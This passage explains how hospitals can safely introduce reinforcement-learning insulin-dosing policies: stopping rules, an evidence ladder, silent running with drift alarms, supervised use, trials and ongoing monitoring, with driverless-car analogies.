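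When the policy stops, someone in the hospital has to decide what happens to the insulin infusion. If a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL and falling by 40 mg/dL an hour, leaving the infusion unchanged could bring it to 40 in two hours, but turning the infusion off could let another patient's glucose rise too high. The hospital's existing protocol is probably the best fallback, if a nurse is free to carry it out.

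Frequent stopping also uses up staff time. A policy that makes hourly decisions for 10 patients makes 240 decisions a day. If it stops and calls staff at 5% of them, staff get 12 calls a day, but at 30% they get 72, or one every 20 minutes. Clinicians who get that many calls may start to answer them without much thought.

A simple rule is to stop when the probability of a harmful action, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the harm from stopping. If a harmful action does 100 units of harm and stopping does 5, the policy should stop when the probability of a harmful action is above 5%. If no clinician is free and the harm from stopping rises to 30, the policy should continue until the probability reaches 30%. It would then take its greatest risks when no one is there to correct it. A hospital can avoid this by treating fewer patients with the policy when staff are busy, and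 a driverless car can avoid it by driving more slowly when it has nowhere to pull over.

### An evidence ladder for healthcare

Zhao's (2026) review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges these kinds of evidence into six rungs. A policy that passes a higher rung must still pass the lower ones. Zhao argues that a good score on historical data isn't evidence that a policy will improve care. The last column of the table applies each rung to a copied insulin policy.

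| Rung | Zhao's question | Example for a copied insulin policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem clinically faithful? | Check that the recorded dose is the dose the patient received |
| Identification | Can historical data support the comparison? | Count how many local patients received the doses the policy would give |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Compare several off-policy estimates and report the effective sample size |
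| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible change? | Simulate patients who are twice or half as sensitive |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Run it silently, then test it in a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitor glucose, overrides and changes in the mix of patients |

The ladder is one researcher's proposal, based on a selective review of the literature, and no study has shown that hospitals that follow it do better. It is mainly useful for showing which stage of testing a policy has reached. Zhao finds that most published studies of treatment policies are retrospective, often based on one or two intensive-care databases. Unlike most, OVISS used records from many outside hospitals, but it was still retrospective.

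Zhao also distinguishes between a prediction that holds in a new hospital and a policy that works there. A model may predict local patients' glucose accurately while clinicians choose the doses. Once the policy chooses them, patients may reach states that were rare before, and the model may be wrong about those. Reports of results should therefore state the hospital, the patients, the staffing and how much authority the policy had. If any of these changes, the hospital should no longer assume the policy is safe.

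### Running the policy without using it

A hospital can introduce a policy in stages. The safest first stage is silent running, in which the policy calculates doses from live data, but clinicians don't see them and treat patients as usual. This shows whether inputs go missing, how often the policy would stop, and how often it would give a dose that clinicians consider dangerous.

Silent running can also reveal a dynamics mismatch if the hospital adds a model that predicts the next state from the present state and the action, which a clone lacks. The hospital can train this model on the expert's records, feed it the doses that local clinicians actually give, and compare its predictions with what happens. No patient has to receive a dose chosen by the policy, because the test uses the clinicians' own doses. If the model predicts that 1 unit will bring a reading of 200 down to 160, but local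 patients keep reaching 120, they respond more strongly than the expert's patients did.

Single readings vary too much to be conclusive, so the hospital can keep a running total. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which glucose fell further than predicted. After each dose, the monitor updates

C = max(0, C + z − 0.5),

and raises an alarm when C passes 5. If each unit lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL instead of 40, and the standard deviation is 20, z is 2 on average after a 1-unit dose. C then grows by about 1.5 per dose and passes 5 after four doses. If the difference is only 10 mg/dL, the alarm takes about 38 doses on average.

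If the predictions are accurate and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 900 doses. A ward that gives 240 doses a day would have one about every four days, so it might prefer a higher threshold. The hospital also needs a separate total for each patient. If one patient in a hundred is twice as sensitive as the rest, the average error across the ward is only 0.4 mg/dL, which a single total for the ward would be very slow to detect.

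If clinicians never give 2 units at 200, silent running can't show what that dose would do. It can still show that 1 unit has twice the expected effect, which is a strong reason not to try 2.

### Supervised and limited use

In supervised use, the clinician sees the recommended dose and can change it, so the hospital is testing the policy and the clinician together. If clinicians correct every dangerous dose, the results will look good even though the policy isn't safe on its own. If they trust the policy too much, they may approve doses they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Zhao recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how long clinicians take to respond, and when they override it. A rise in overrides for one group of patients could be an early sign that the group responds differently to treatment.

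The policy can next act alone within narrow limits. For example, a hospital might let it change an infusion by no more than half a unit an hour, only for patients whose first responses matched the predictions, and only when a nurse is nearby. A car maker could start with dry roads and low speeds. These limits keep mistakes reversible, so feedback can correct them.

A controlled trial is still the best way to find out whether patients benefit. In both African trials, early measurements improved while more patients died, and neither silent running nor a few weeks of supervised use would likely have revealed the extra deaths. A trial would need about 1,140 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in dangerous low glucose from 2% to 4% of patients.

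### Monitoring after introduction

Hospitals should keep comparing predicted and observed states after the policy goes into use, because patients, staff and equipment change. Zhao advises hospitals to track the policy's actions, outcomes for each patient group, overrides and data quality, and to review or withdraw the policy if these shift. The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the policy off and what will replace it.

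A car can make the same comparison many times a minute. If it commands a deceleration of 3 m/s² and achieves only 2, the road may be slippery or the brakes may be failing, and in either case it should slow down. If the car has only braked gently, the absence of an alarm is not evidence of good grip. The car can also use warnings from vehicles ahead if it allows for differences in tyres and weight.

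In a hospital, a copied policy becomes harder to evaluate as more clinicians follow it. New charts increasingly record the doses it recommends, so agreement between the policy and the charts rises automatically, and there are fewer examples of other doses for comparison. To keep learning whether another dose would be better, the hospital has to preserve some variation, for example by choosing at random between doses that its clinicians consider equally good.
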